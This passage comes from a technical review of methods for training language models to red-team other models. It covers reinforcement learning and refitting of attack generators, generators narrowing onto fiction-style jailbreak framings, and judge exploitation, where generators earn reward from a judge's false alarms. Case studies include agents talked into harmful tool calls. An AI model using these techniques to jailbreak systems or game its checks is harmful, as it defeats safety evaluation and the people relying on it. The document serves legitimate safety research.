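$$J_\beta(p)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $p$. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $p=p^*$, so $p^*$ is the unique optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with $p_0$ as the prior and $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ as the evidence.

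With $\beta=0.3$, the three factors in the example are 1.07 for small talk, 1.95 for embarrassing moments and 14.4 for invisibility. With $\beta=0.1$, they are 1.22, 7.39 and 2,981.

| Generator | Small talk (%) | Embarrassing moments (%) | Invisibility (%) | Failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| One refit | 40.9 | 40.9 | 18.2 | 23.5 |
| Two refits | 3.5 | 34.7 | 61.8 | 56.4 |
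| Three refits | 0.1 | 12.3 | 87.6 | 72.5 |
| KL optimum, $\beta=0.3$ | 75.1 | 13.7 | 11.2 | 13.2 |
| KL optimum, $\beta=0.1$ | 3.5 | 2.1 | 94.4 | 76.0 |

Three refits and the optimum at $\beta=0.1$ give similar failure rates, but the refitted generator writes about six times as many questions about embarrassing moments, because refitting depends on *ratios* of failure probabilities and the KL optimum on *differences*. The failure probability is 20% for embarrassing moments and 2% for small talk, so each refit multiplies the ratio of embarrassing-moment questions to small-talk questions by ten. The KL optimum multiplies that ratio only once, and with a difference of 18 percentage points and $\beta=0.1$, the factor is $e^{1.8}$, or about six. If the aim is to keep the moderately successful test cases, a few rounds of refitting look better here than a weak KL penalty.

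Because $f(x)^k=e^{k\log f(x)}$, refitting $k$ times gives the KL optimum with $\log f(x)$ as the reward and $\beta=1/k$. Ferbach and colleagues point out the corresponding equivalence in their setting, where each round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r(x)}$ if users choose among very many samples.

The same formula helps to explain why the 2022 results changed so sharply with the penalty. In that loss $\beta=\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, and the reward was $-\log(1-r)$, with $r$ the judge's probability. Consider a question whose replies always score the same $r$. Ignoring the normalisation of rewards during training, the optimum multiplies its probability by

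$$e^{-\log(1-r)/\beta}=(1-r)^{-1/\beta}$$

For a question with $r=0.99$, that factor is 1,000 at $\alpha=0.4$ and about 46,000 at $\alpha=0.3$. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.3 therefore made such a question about 46 times more attractive relative to harmless ones. The real runs may not have reached these optima, but the pull towards a single very effective question was clearly much stronger at $\alpha=0.3$.

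The effect of a given $\beta$ therefore depends on the scale of the reward and on how good the generator is to begin with. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) works this out for the case in which each output either always passes the check or never does. To reach a 90% success rate, a model that starts at 10% needs $\beta\approx0.23$, while one that starts at 50% needs $\beta\approx0.45$. Dymetman suggests choosing the target success rate first and calculating $\beta$ from it.

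### Actor-critic, PPO and GRPO

The formulas describe where training would end up, and the algorithms differ in how they approach that result from a limited number of noisy samples.

The drawback of *actor-critic* methods, such as the one DeepMind used on Gopher, is that you also have to train the critic, which isn't much use until its predictions are reasonably good. The scale of the rewards also shifts as the generator improves. Perez and colleagues handled this with PopArt, which keeps rescaling the values the critic has to predict.

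*Proximal policy optimization* (PPO) addresses a different problem. Test cases are expensive, because each one needs an answer from the target and a verdict from the judge, so it is tempting to take several gradient steps on the same batch. After the first step, though, the batch comes from a generator that no longer exists. PPO keeps track of how far each token's probability has moved since the batch was drawn:

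$$\rho_t=\frac{p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{p_{\mathrm{old}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})}$$

It then maximises

$$\min\bigl(\rho_t A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A\bigr)$$

where $A$ is the *advantage*, the amount by which the reward beat expectations. Here *clip* replaces a ratio outside the interval with the nearest endpoint. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, suppose a token in a successful test case had probability 0.10. Raising it to 0.12 increases the objective, and raising it any further doesn't. For an unsuccessful test case, the incentive to lower the probability runs out at 0.08. Clipping only removes the incentive to go further; it doesn't stop a token from overshooting because of updates to other tokens. And if each batch gets only a single step, $\rho_t$ is always 1 and clipping has no effect.

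*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does away with the critic. The generator writes a group of test cases for the same prompt, typically one that names a behaviour to elicit, and the group supplies its own baseline:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in test case $i$ gets the advantage $A_i$. The update otherwise follows PPO, with clipping and usually a KL penalty.

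Suppose a group has 16 test cases and four of them make the target fail. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each successful test case gets an advantage of 1.73 and each unsuccessful one gets $-0.58$. If only one succeeds, it gets 3.87 and the others get $-0.26$. If 15 succeed, they get just 0.26 each, and the unsuccessful one gets $-3.87$. GRPO therefore rewards rare successes heavily at first, and later, when nearly every test case succeeds, it mostly penalizes the few that don't.

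If all 16 rewards are equal, each equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the generator learns nothing from the group, whether all the test cases succeeded or none did. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator or set the advantage to zero.) For a generator with a failure rate of 4.4%, the chance that a group of 16 contains no success is $0.956^{16}$, or about 49%. About half the queries to the target would be wasted. An actor-critic method could still learn from them, because it compares each reward with a critic's estimate learned from earlier batches.

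GRPO is now common in this field. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites several generators that other groups trained with it for jailbreaks and prompt injection, and also uses it to train generators against GPT-4.1. An earlier group found GRPO unstable when training a generator and target together and switched to a different method, but Bullwinkel and colleagues report stable runs with a design that normalises several reward signals separately.

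### Cost and stability

Refitting is simpler to run than reinforcement learning. The tester can generate all the test cases in one go, send them to the target, and fine-tune later with standard software. Reinforcement learning has to keep the generator, the target and the judge running together, because each update needs fresh samples. Singh and colleagues cite the computing resources this requires as a reason to prefer refitting for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. A KL penalty also needs the reference model's probabilities, but this takes little extra memory if training changes only a small add-on to the network, as in the runs by Bullwinkel and colleagues. Switching the add-on off then recovers the reference model.

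*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains why refitting is also more stable. The log-probability of a successful text can rise only to zero, so an objective built from successes alone has a ceiling. Adding unsuccessful texts with negative weights removes that ceiling, because their log-probabilities can fall without limit. Drawing new samples normally keeps them from falling indefinitely, since a text that has become very improbable stops appearing. An algorithm that keeps reusing an old batch can ruin the model by repeatedly lowering the probability of the same unsuccessful texts.

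The evidence is less clear on whether reinforcement learning is worth the trouble, and most of it comes from mathematics, not red teaming. Havrilla and colleagues compared expert iteration with PPO on school mathematics problems, using Llama-2 models. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 41% before training, 48% after expert iteration and at most 46% after PPO. Both methods needed a similar number of samples, on the order of a million at most. Havrilla and colleagues think PPO had little advantage because the models hardly explored beyond the solutions they could already produce.

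Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, got the opposite result with GRPO and a newer 4-billion-parameter model. The task was to filter and transform ranges of integers and report a count or a sum. Both methods used the same problems and answer checker. Refitting had the advantage of 27 tuning runs, while GRPO used a single recipe from earlier work. GRPO still scored 8.4 points higher on easy problems and 9.2 points higher on a mixed set, with 19,200 sampled solutions for each method. On a selected set of problems that the model sometimes solved, GRPO led by 10.9 points, and three rounds of refitting closed only 3.2 points of that gap.

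The selected data show one reason why. Of the 7,961 correct solutions that refitting kept from the mixed set, only 595 were for hard problems. Because of the factor $p_0(x)f(x)$, a single refit mostly copies outputs that were already common and fairly successful, like the small talk in the example. GRPO made most of its gains on the hard problems. Refitting also didn't save much computation in training. On the mixed set it took 1,992 optimiser steps, compared with 300 for GRPO, though it processed fewer tokens (15.9 million against 23 million). On the easy set it processed almost four times as many tokens as GRPO.

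The two studies differ in the model, the algorithm and the amount of data, so they don't really contradict each other. In Chaudhry's experiment there were only 100 training problems or fewer, and refitting may do relatively better with thousands. For red teaming, the more interesting result may be another of Chaudhry's. With 64 attempts per problem, the untrained model already solved 98% of a set of 100 problems, and the models trained with GRPO solved about 96%. GRPO turned occasional successes into reliable ones without adding new ones. If the same holds for generators, reinforcement learning will be good at raising the failure rate and less good at discovering kinds of failure that the original generator would never have hit on. (With a starting point of 98%, admittedly, there was hardly any room for improvement.)

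### Why the generator narrows

The optimum under a KL penalty accounts for some narrowing, because a small $\beta$ turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. But it doesn't explain why generators often drop one of two kinds of test case that work equally well. Both the optimum and refitting would keep the two kinds in the same proportion as in the reference model.

Without a penalty, the objective doesn't prevent the generator from dropping some effective test cases. Any mixture of equally effective test cases gets the same score, so which ones the generator keeps producing depends on chance and on how easy they are to learn.

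When the KL penalty is weak, the network's own limits can also reduce variety. Dymetman argues that repeating one sequence is about the easiest thing a language model can learn, whereas covering all the successful sequences in the right proportions requires coordination at every token. In a toy experiment, a model writes three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, so nine of the 27 possible sequences are valid, but the model can't see the first token when it writes the last. At $\beta=0.2$, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At $\beta=0.1$, it put 97% on just one of them. The experiment shows how a KL penalty can fail to protect variety, but real generators are far more flexible than this toy model, so it doesn't establish how often that happens.

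Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their generators settled on a few ways of framing a request. They tried two existing methods to keep token choice more random. One helped slightly but was hard to tune, and the other did not change the dominant strategy.

In November 2026, Tava published two studies that followed this narrowing update by update. The first is the study whose three generators each lost more than a third of their variety. Both studies used GRPO to train a Qwen generator against a much smaller target, Phi-4-mini, and rewarded the generator only for success. For each update, the generator wrote 16 test cases for each of 96 harmful behaviours. In the main set-up, Tava also trained the target to resist after every second generator update. To measure variety, Tava had the generator write eight test cases for each of 26 other behaviours and calculated the average embedding distance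 between those for the same behaviour. *Retention* is that distance divided by its value before training.

Each of the three runs in the first study had 24 generator updates and 12 target updates. Tava decided in advance to count a run as narrowed if the whole 95% confidence interval for retention was below 0.75 while the generator was still effective. All three runs met this standard after 24 updates, but none did after 8 or 16.

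The narrowing took time to appear. In two of the three runs, variety first increased, with retention peaking at 1.41 or higher within the first two updates. Retention first dropped below 0.75 at updates 12, 10 and 11 in the three runs, but it fluctuated and stayed clearly below that level only from about update 20. Over the same period, the share of behaviours on which the first attempt succeeded rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 81%. Requests framed as fiction or thought experiments grew from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. Tava stopped after seeing that all three runs were below the threshold at update 22, which makes the final confidence intervals somewhat optimistic.

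The second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), looked for the source of the narrowing by comparing the main set-up with one in which the target stayed fixed and one in which the generator's learning rate was halved. Each set-up was run once, again with 24 generator updates.

| Run | Retention after 12 updates | Retention after 24 updates | First update below 0.75 | Successful test cases after 24 updates (%) |
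|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target updated | 0.891 | 0.552 | 16 | 84 |
| Target fixed | 0.496 | 0.519 | 10 | 67 |
| Target updated, half learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 19 | 53 |

(The last column gives success against the original, untrained target.)

Tava concludes that updating the target delayed narrowing by about six generator updates but did not prevent it. The evidence that it did not prevent narrowing is good, since all four runs at the normal learning rate with an updated target eventually narrowed. The evidence for a six-update delay is much weaker. In the first study, runs with an updated target crossed the same threshold at updates 10 to 12, about when the run with a fixed target did. The fixed-target run had clearly lower retention at update 12 than any of the other four, so there may well be some delay. But that run's first two updates were also unusually large, with KL divergences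 from the reference model of 192 and then 2,562, when most updates in the study stayed below 3. The target's first scheduled update came after those two, so fixing the target can't have caused them.

Halving the learning rate mostly seems to have slowed training down. After 12 updates, the generator had lost almost no variety, but only 16% of its test cases succeeded. When Tava compared the runs at similar success rates, its test cases were no more varied than those from the full-rate run.

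In all 72 updates of the first study, the successful test cases were closer together than the full set, so each update trained the generator towards a narrower group than the one it had just produced. Test cases succeeded more often if they resembled an earlier success (by 10 to 15 percentage points) or had the most common four-word opening (by 5 to 16 points).

An edge of that size seems enough to explain how one opening came to dominate, without any exotic mechanism. In the run with an updated target, the most common opening appeared in 7% to 16% of test cases around updates 7 to 11 and in 83% to 88% by the end. Suppose each update acted like one perfect refit, multiplying the odds of the opening by the ratio of success rates. The rates were 35% and 21% in updates 7 to 12, and 62% and 52% in the last six. The opening's share would then rise from 12% to 85% in 7 updates at the earlier ratio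 or 21 at the later one. The actual rise took about 13 updates. This check is rough, since the most common opening may not have been the same one throughout.

The KL penalty was too weak to matter much. Tava set $\beta$ to 0.005, so at the optimum an advantage of just 5 percentage points multiplies a test case's relative probability by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, which is at most 0.5 for 0/1 rewards, weakens the penalty's relative effect further. The way GRPO treated test cases without the common opening probably also contributed. From update 17 on, these test cases had clearly negative advantages, even though about half of them still worked, while those with the opening had an average advantage near zero.

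Some of the measured decline occurred because test cases got longer during training, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. Comparing texts of similar length raises the final retention in the second study from 0.55 to 0.68 with an updated target, from 0.52 to 0.57 with a fixed one, and from 0.71 to 0.84 at half the learning rate. A measure based on shared three-word sequences hardly changed during training. The generators were converging on an approach while continuing to vary the words, so a tester who looked only at wording could have missed the convergence.

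Tava did not change the reward to see whether variety survives, which would settle the cause. It is also unclear why the dominant pattern had an advantage. The target may really have been weaker against it, but the generator may also have been partly learning what the classifier accepts, because a single classifier judged every attempt and no human checked its verdicts.

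## Deciding whether the target has failed

Refitting and reinforcement learning both reinforce the judge's false alarms along with the real failures, so much depends on the choice of judge.

### Four kinds of judge

A single project may need several kinds of judge. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator trained against financial-services guardrails, which screen a language model's inputs and outputs. When the goal is to extract an assistant's hidden instructions, a program searches the answer for eight-word sequences from a collection of such instructions. When the goal is to slip personal data past a detector, the reward comes from the detector's confidence scores. For breaches of policy, a language model grades the answer.

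A trained classifier, like the one Perez and colleagues used, returns a probability, so the generator gets partial credit when the target nearly fails. It can detect things that are hard to define exactly, such as offensive language. But a classifier is reliable only on answers that resemble its training examples, and training the generator changes the answers the classifier receives.

A pattern match or program usually gives a yes or a no. It suits failures with a precise form, such as a phone number in the answer, but it misses the same content in another form, such as a number spelled out in words. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of automatic checkers, most of them for mathematics and code. Rule-based checkers of mathematical answers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they recognised only 86% to 93% of the correct ones on average. Programs make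 the opposite error, accepting wrong answers, when they test a stand-in for what matters. One logic benchmark checked only whether a proposed rule gave the right labels, and trained models learned to list the labels instead of finding the rule.

If the target is an agent, which acts through tools such as email or payment software, the judge can inspect what it did. This too is normally a yes/no check. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) uses scripts that check the final state of files, databases and websites for damage, such as a deleted protected file. These scripts miss unsafe attempts that didn't succeed, so GPT-4.1 also reads the agent's intermediate steps. Scripts also can't judge cases that depend on meaning, such as whether a message was defamatory. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) therefore uses programs for violations that tool calls or environment changes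 can prove, and a language model for those that require interpreting the request or the content.

A language model given a written question or rubric can judge almost anything, either with a yes or no or on a scale. The judge in *RedDarwin* (2026) grades answers from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full, specific compliance), and only a 5 counts as a success. Grades give GRPO a training signal even when every attempt in a group has failed, because they distinguish partial engagement from a flat refusal, as Liu and colleagues point out. Language model judges often accept answers they should reject. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, when asked to mark answers to questions, accepted answers consisting only of punctuation up to 35% of the time.

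### Building a classifier from the target's own outputs

Perez and colleagues started with a classifier trained on other chatbots' conversations. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023) objects that a developer who already has a good classifier can use it to filter the target's outputs, so red teaming adds little. It proposes that testers start with only a rough idea of the harm and build the classifier as they go.

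In the *explore* step, testers sample many outputs from the target, turn each into a vector, group the vectors into clusters and draw equally from every cluster, so that unusual outputs are well represented. In the *establish* step, people choose a set of labels that defines the failure and apply it to the sample. An ensemble of five classifiers then learns to predict the labels. In the *exploit* step, PPO trains GPT-2 Large to write prompts whose completions the classifiers score as failures. The reward also includes a term for variety within each batch.

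For a first test, Casper and colleagues replaced the human labellers with an existing toxicity classifier. It marked under 1% of 80,000 sentences sampled from GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) as toxic. An ensemble trained on the classifier's labels recognised more than 99% of the non-toxic sentences in a validation set and 76% of the toxic ones. Two generators trained against the ensemble then elicited completions from GPT-2 XL, and the original classifier marked 31% of these as toxic on average. This is slightly stronger evidence than a score from the ensemble, which supplied the reward, but the two probably share some mistakes because the ensemble learned from the classifier's labels. When the reward had no term for variety, the generator mostly repeated two words, and none of the completions were toxic.

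In the main experiment, Casper and colleagues looked for false statements from text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. They prompted it for interesting facts, filtered out text that didn't look like factual claims, and hired contractors to label 20,000 statements as "true by common knowledge", "false by common knowledge" or "neither". They added "neither" after seeing how many outputs were opinions, vague claims or obscure facts. Two contractors labelled each statement, and they agreed on only 60.5% of statements. The combined labels were 60% true, 22% false and 18% neither. Casper and colleagues called the resulting dataset CommonClaim.

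For comparison, they trained other generators against classifiers built from CREAK, an existing dataset of about 11,500 claims labelled true or false, and against classifiers built from ChatGPT's labels for the CommonClaim statements.

| Source of the classifier's labels | Original outputs flagged as false (%) | Completions flagged after training (%) | Typical completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (CommonClaim) | 30 | 74 | Political text |
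| CREAK | 61 | 95 | Toxic or violent text, neither true nor false |
| ChatGPT | 17 | 76 | Toxic text or code-like nonsense |

Casper and colleagues found no apparent tendency towards falsehood when they read samples from the CREAK and ChatGPT runs, even though the CREAK classifier looks best by recorded failure rate. The generators had found text that the classifiers labeled false for no good reason. This is *judge exploitation*, in which a generator earns reward from the judge's mistakes instead of from real failures. A "neither" label wasn't enough to prevent it, since the ChatGPT labels included one too.

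The evidence for the CommonClaim classifier is weaker than the evidence against the other two. Its 74% also comes from the classifiers that supplied the reward, and no one labelled the final completions. The classifier recognised only 44% of the false validation statements and 19% of the "neither" ones. If those rates held for the whole sample, it correctly flagged about 10% of the outputs ($0.22\times0.44$) but flagged 30% in total, so about two thirds of its flags were wrong before the generator was trained.

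The training data contained hardly any false statements about politics. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier had generalised and learned that the target's political claims were often false. It could equally mean that the classifier had little relevant data to learn from. The examples they publish are mostly sentence fragments about politicians and parties, and a person might well have labelled many of them "neither".

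Validation accuracy would have been a poor predictor of whether the generator could exploit a classifier. The classifiers trained on ChatGPT labels did better on their own validation labels, recognising 63% of the false statements and 58% of the "neither" ones, but the generator still exploited them.

### Slingshot: a reward from tool calls

*David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026) avoids much of this problem by checking the target's actions. The target manages simulated email, bank, travel and workplace-chat accounts. The generator, Slingshot, has no tools and tries to talk the target into doing something it would normally refuse. The environment records a success if the target made the specified tool calls with the right arguments, or if a sensitive string leaked. The generator and target are Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, respectively.

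Because successes are rare at first, the reward has other parts:

$$R=(R_{\text{success}}+R_{\text{shape}})\;P_{\text{quit}}\;P_{\text{refusal}}\;P_{\text{gibberish}}$$

$R_{\text{success}}$ is 0 or 1. $R_{\text{shape}}$ is between 0 and 1, and comes from a language model that scores how coherent the generator's strategy is, whether or not it worked. The remaining factors are normally 1, but a refusal multiplies the reward by 0.5, the target ending the conversation multiplies it by 0.4, and garbled or repetitive text multiplies it by 0.2 or less. An attempt with a coherence score of 0.8 therefore gets a reward of 1.8 if it succeeds, 0.8 if it fails, and 0.4 if it fails with a refusal.

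The generator can thus earn up to half the maximum reward without causing any failure, by getting a high score from the language model. This may distort training, but it can't inflate the reported failure rates, which come only from the environment. Removing the shaping term lowered the final failure rate from 67.0% to 58.5%, although the two runs also differed in how many messages the generator could send during training.

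Some targets fail at harmful tasks because they are incompetent, and training on those tasks would only teach the generator to give clearer instructions. To avoid this, Nellessen and Kachman ran the untrained generator 100 times on each task and kept those where most unsuccessful attempts involved a refusal. They trained on 70 tasks with an initial success rate of 6% to 20%, and tested on 41 others with a rate above zero but no more than 6%. All the tasks were variations on a set of handwritten scenarios, so some test tasks may closely resemble training tasks.

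The table gives failure rates on the 41 held-out tasks. The untrained generator was given a prompt that either stated only the goal or also suggested adversarial strategies.

| Target | Untrained, plain prompt (%) | Untrained, adversarial prompt (%) | Slingshot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B (used in training) | 0.5 | 1.7 | 67.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1 | 9.5 | 57.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7 | 28.3 | 56.0 |
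| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |

The improvement against the training target is very large, and an action check makes a judging error an unlikely explanation. The transfer results are less impressive than they first appear. Gemini 2.5 Flash already failed 40.7% of the time when the untrained generator simply pursued the goal, so training added about 15 points to its failure rate. Against the last three targets, Slingshot did worse than the untrained generator with the adversarial prompt.

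A generator can evidently narrow its range of attacks even when the judge is trustworthy. Nellessen and Kachman's generator settled on short, command-like messages of about 70 tokens, even when it could use 1,024, although they had expected elaborate social engineering. A generator limited to one message did nearly as well in training as one allowed three, with peak success rates of 73.1% and 77.4%.

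### How false alarms take over

Suppose a generator writes 100,000 test cases and the target fails on 100 of them. The judge catches 90% of the real failures and wrongly flags 1% of the other answers, so it flags 90 real failures and 999 harmless answers. The judge is right 99% of the time, yet only 8.3% of the cases it flags are real failures. Refitting the generator on the flagged cases would mostly train it to write cases that the judge wrongly flags.

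What happens after that depends on whether the mistakes are repeatable. They might be random, so that every harmless answer has a 1% chance of a flag each time. Or the same 999 test cases might trigger a false alarm every time, perhaps because the answers share a phrase that the judge dislikes. With perfect refitting, and a target that always responds to a given test case in the same way, the two possibilities diverge quickly:

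| Generator | Real failure rate (%) | Recorded failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| One refit, random mistakes | 8.3 | 8.4 |
| Two refits, random mistakes | 89.0 | 80.2 |
| One refit, repeatable mistakes | 8.3 | 99.2 |
| Two refits, repeatable mistakes | 7.5 | 99.3 |

Random false alarms mostly disappear at the second refit, because those test cases have only a 1% chance of being flagged again, but repeatable false alarms remain through every round. The run that went wrong has the better recorded rates, so a tester who looked only at those rates would prefer it.

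Experiments outside red teaming show the same split. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a deliberately corrupted checker. Moderate random errors slowed learning but barely changed the final result. The result was much worse when the checker accepted any answer containing a particular word. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy was 85.6% with a correct checker, stuck at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and collapsed to 0.6% when it was "python". In the last case, the model had switched to writing code-like text and making up the output. Egashira and colleagues found that collapse could happen even when the checker initially accepted very few wrong answers.

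Tolerance of random errors can be striking. In the coding experiments of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the peak score on unit tests was 0.892 with 5% errors in each direction and 0.869 with 30%. (It was still 0.781 with 50%, where the verdict is a coin flip, so much of the score can't have come from the reward.)

In these experiments, the model in training writes the text that the checker reads. A red-teaming generator has to get the *target* to write that text, which should make the checker harder to exploit. The generators trained by Casper and colleagues still exploited their checker, though the targets readily continued almost any text they received.

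### Judge accuracy on optimised outputs

Developers usually validate a judge on a fixed set of answers, but training changes the answers it has to judge. Wang (2026) studied this shift in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, training small models on school mathematics with a language model's approval as the reward. The judges saw each solution but no answer key. Wang set their thresholds so that they accepted 80% of correct solutions before training, when they also accepted 16% to 56% of wrong ones. After 100 to 150 training steps, they accepted 47% to 99% of wrong solutions, while average accuracy on held-out problems did not rise by more than four points in any of the 12 pairings of model and judge.

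Among the Qwen judges, bigger ones were harder to fool. Against the smaller of the two trained models, judges with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters ended up accepting 99%, 86% and 47% of wrong solutions. But a Llama judge with 8 billion parameters ended up accepting 76%, and an OLMo judge with 7 billion accepted 89%, so a bigger judge is not always harder to fool. Wang used no KL penalty, which probably made the judges easier to exploit.

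The largest human check on red-teaming outputs comes from Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They ran five attack methods, some of which use a judge's feedback, against four open models. People then labelled 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. Only 1,437 (about 22%) were actually harmful. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups, but its description of how the ratings are distributed supports the counts.) On a balanced subset, other widely used safety judges were right little more than half the time.

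That near-chance accuracy was measured only on answers that one judge had already flagged, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Flagged answers are still the ones that matter for training, because they earn the reward. Schwinn and colleagues also found that people judged the answers no more harmful as the attacks progressed. In one comparison, the attack with the highest recorded success rate had the lowest once they corrected for false alarms.

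Judges look much more accurate in other recent checks. In *RedDarwin*, one person agreed with the judge on 95 of 100 answers and another on 96. *ATTCK-R* (2026) compared three judges with human labels on 300 conversations and got F1 scores of 86%, 66% and 62%. The best judge wrongly flagged about 12% of harmless conversations and missed about 15% of violations. These results are compatible with those of Schwinn and colleagues, because the samples weren't limited to flagged answers and *RedDarwin* has a strict rule that only a score of 5 counts as a failure.

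### What helps

A common precaution is to evaluate the generator with a second judge that was not used in training. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) does this with GPT-4o and adds human ratings, which agreed substantially with the automatic scores. If the second judge's failure rate is far below the first's, the generator has probably exploited the first. Agreement is harder to interpret, because judges make many of the same mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found cases where several judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong, and averaging their scores didn't help. *REPRO* (2026), which used one judge to steer its search, found no false alarms when it rescored successes with other evaluation prompts, but it acknowledges that this does not set an upper limit on the share of false successes.

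Human checks on samples give a direct estimate of that share. In the example with 1,089 flagged cases, labelling 200 at random would turn up about 17 real failures, enough to show that roughly nine flags in ten were false. However, labelling flagged cases does not reveal the failures that the judge missed, and a check made before training soon goes out of date. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker on every tenth training step, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but Gupta and Joshi report that preventing collapse took a perfect check on every second step, which human labellers could hardly keep up with.

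Human labels also make it possible to correct a recorded failure rate, along the lines of *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). If the judge flags a share $a$ of harmless answers and misses a share $b$ of real failures, a recorded rate $\hat p$ implies a true rate of

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p-a}{1-a-b}$$

In the example, $(0.01089-0.01)/0.89$ gives the correct 0.1%. But if the tester had estimated $a$ as 1.1% instead of 1%, the answer would be slightly below zero. The correction works well for common failures but is very sensitive to such errors when failures are rare. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that a judge has the same error rates on different models. The same caution should apply to a single target before and after the generator has trained against it.

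Asking the judge narrower questions is an easy improvement. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that a language model came closest to human judgement on specific, factual criteria. "Did the answer contain the customer's address?" is a better question than "Was the answer unsafe?", but a judge can still answer a specific question wrongly. Liu and colleagues gave their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, the exact objective and a rule against crediting unrelated faults. They still found 274 cases in which it credited a success although the target had not done what the objective specified. A specialised model, Jev, rejected 81% of these but only about a third of all the successes that Opus had credited, so it wasn't merely stricter.

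Programs can eliminate some mistakes, including mistakes about the test case itself. In the personal-data task, the generator is supposed to hide a given name or number from a detector. If it leaves the data out, the detector finds nothing, which looks like a success for the generator. Liu and colleagues therefore give credit only if a direct match finds the prescribed value in the test case. (OpenAI's GPT-Red also has validity checks.) Literal matching can reject legitimate disguises, such as unusual characters, so Liu and colleagues tested language models as replacements. On 800 pairs of values and test cases, the best model wrongly reported a missing value as present 2.5% of the time and overlooked a value that was present 3% of the time.

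Many action checks still include a language model, which an agent may learn to fool. In reinforcement learning experiments with *Gaia2* (2026), a test environment for agents, the agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its tool calls, which confused the language model checking their content into wrongly approving them. Adding a style check solved the problem in later runs.

Retraining judges on their mistakes can also work for a while. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which fine-tuning judges on phrases that had fooled them cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42. A new search then found other phrases that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

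## Rewarding test cases that differ from earlier ones

Even with a reliable judge, a generator can keep producing versions of the same question, because the thousandth version gets the same reward as the first. Several groups have therefore added a reward for variety to the training objective.

### Why randomness is not enough

The simplest remedy is to make the generator more random. A tester can raise the sampling temperature, which makes the next-token probabilities more even, or add an *entropy bonus* to the reward. Entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$, is high when a generator spreads its probability over many texts.

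A generator that picks at random among ten effective questions has an entropy of $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, no matter how long it runs. After 1,000 test cases it has produced each question about 100 times, and the next repeat is rewarded as much as the first. Entropy also treats rewordings of the same question as different test cases. A generator that picks among 1,000 equally likely rewordings of one question therefore has a higher entropy (6.9) than one that picks among 100 equally likely, unrelated questions (4.6).

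Hong and colleagues identify the missing ingredient as memory. Neither the judge's score nor the KL penalty depends on what the generator has already written, so it can stay random and keep repeating itself. An entropy bonus doesn't change that. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ and an entropy bonus of weight $\lambda_E$, the optimum is

$$p^*(x)\propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda_E)}\,e^{r(x)/(\beta+\lambda_E)}$$

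which is still a fixed distribution. The bonus also undoes much of the KL penalty's work. With the weights Hong and colleagues use, $\beta=0.001$ and $\lambda_E=0.01$, the exponent on the reference model is 1/11. If two texts earn the same reward and one is a million times less probable under the reference model, the optimum makes it only 3.5 times less probable. That may be one reason why they needed a separate penalty for gibberish in their experiments with instructions.

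### Curiosity-driven red teaming

Their method borrows from reinforcement learning research in which an agent earns extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The generator is trained to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{p(x\mid z)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid z)}-\lambda_E\log p(x\mid z)+\lambda_B B_{\mathrm{BLEU}}(x)+\lambda_C B_{\cos}(x)\right]$$

The first two terms are the judge's score and the KL penalty, and the third is the entropy bonus. The last two reward novelty in wording and in meaning:

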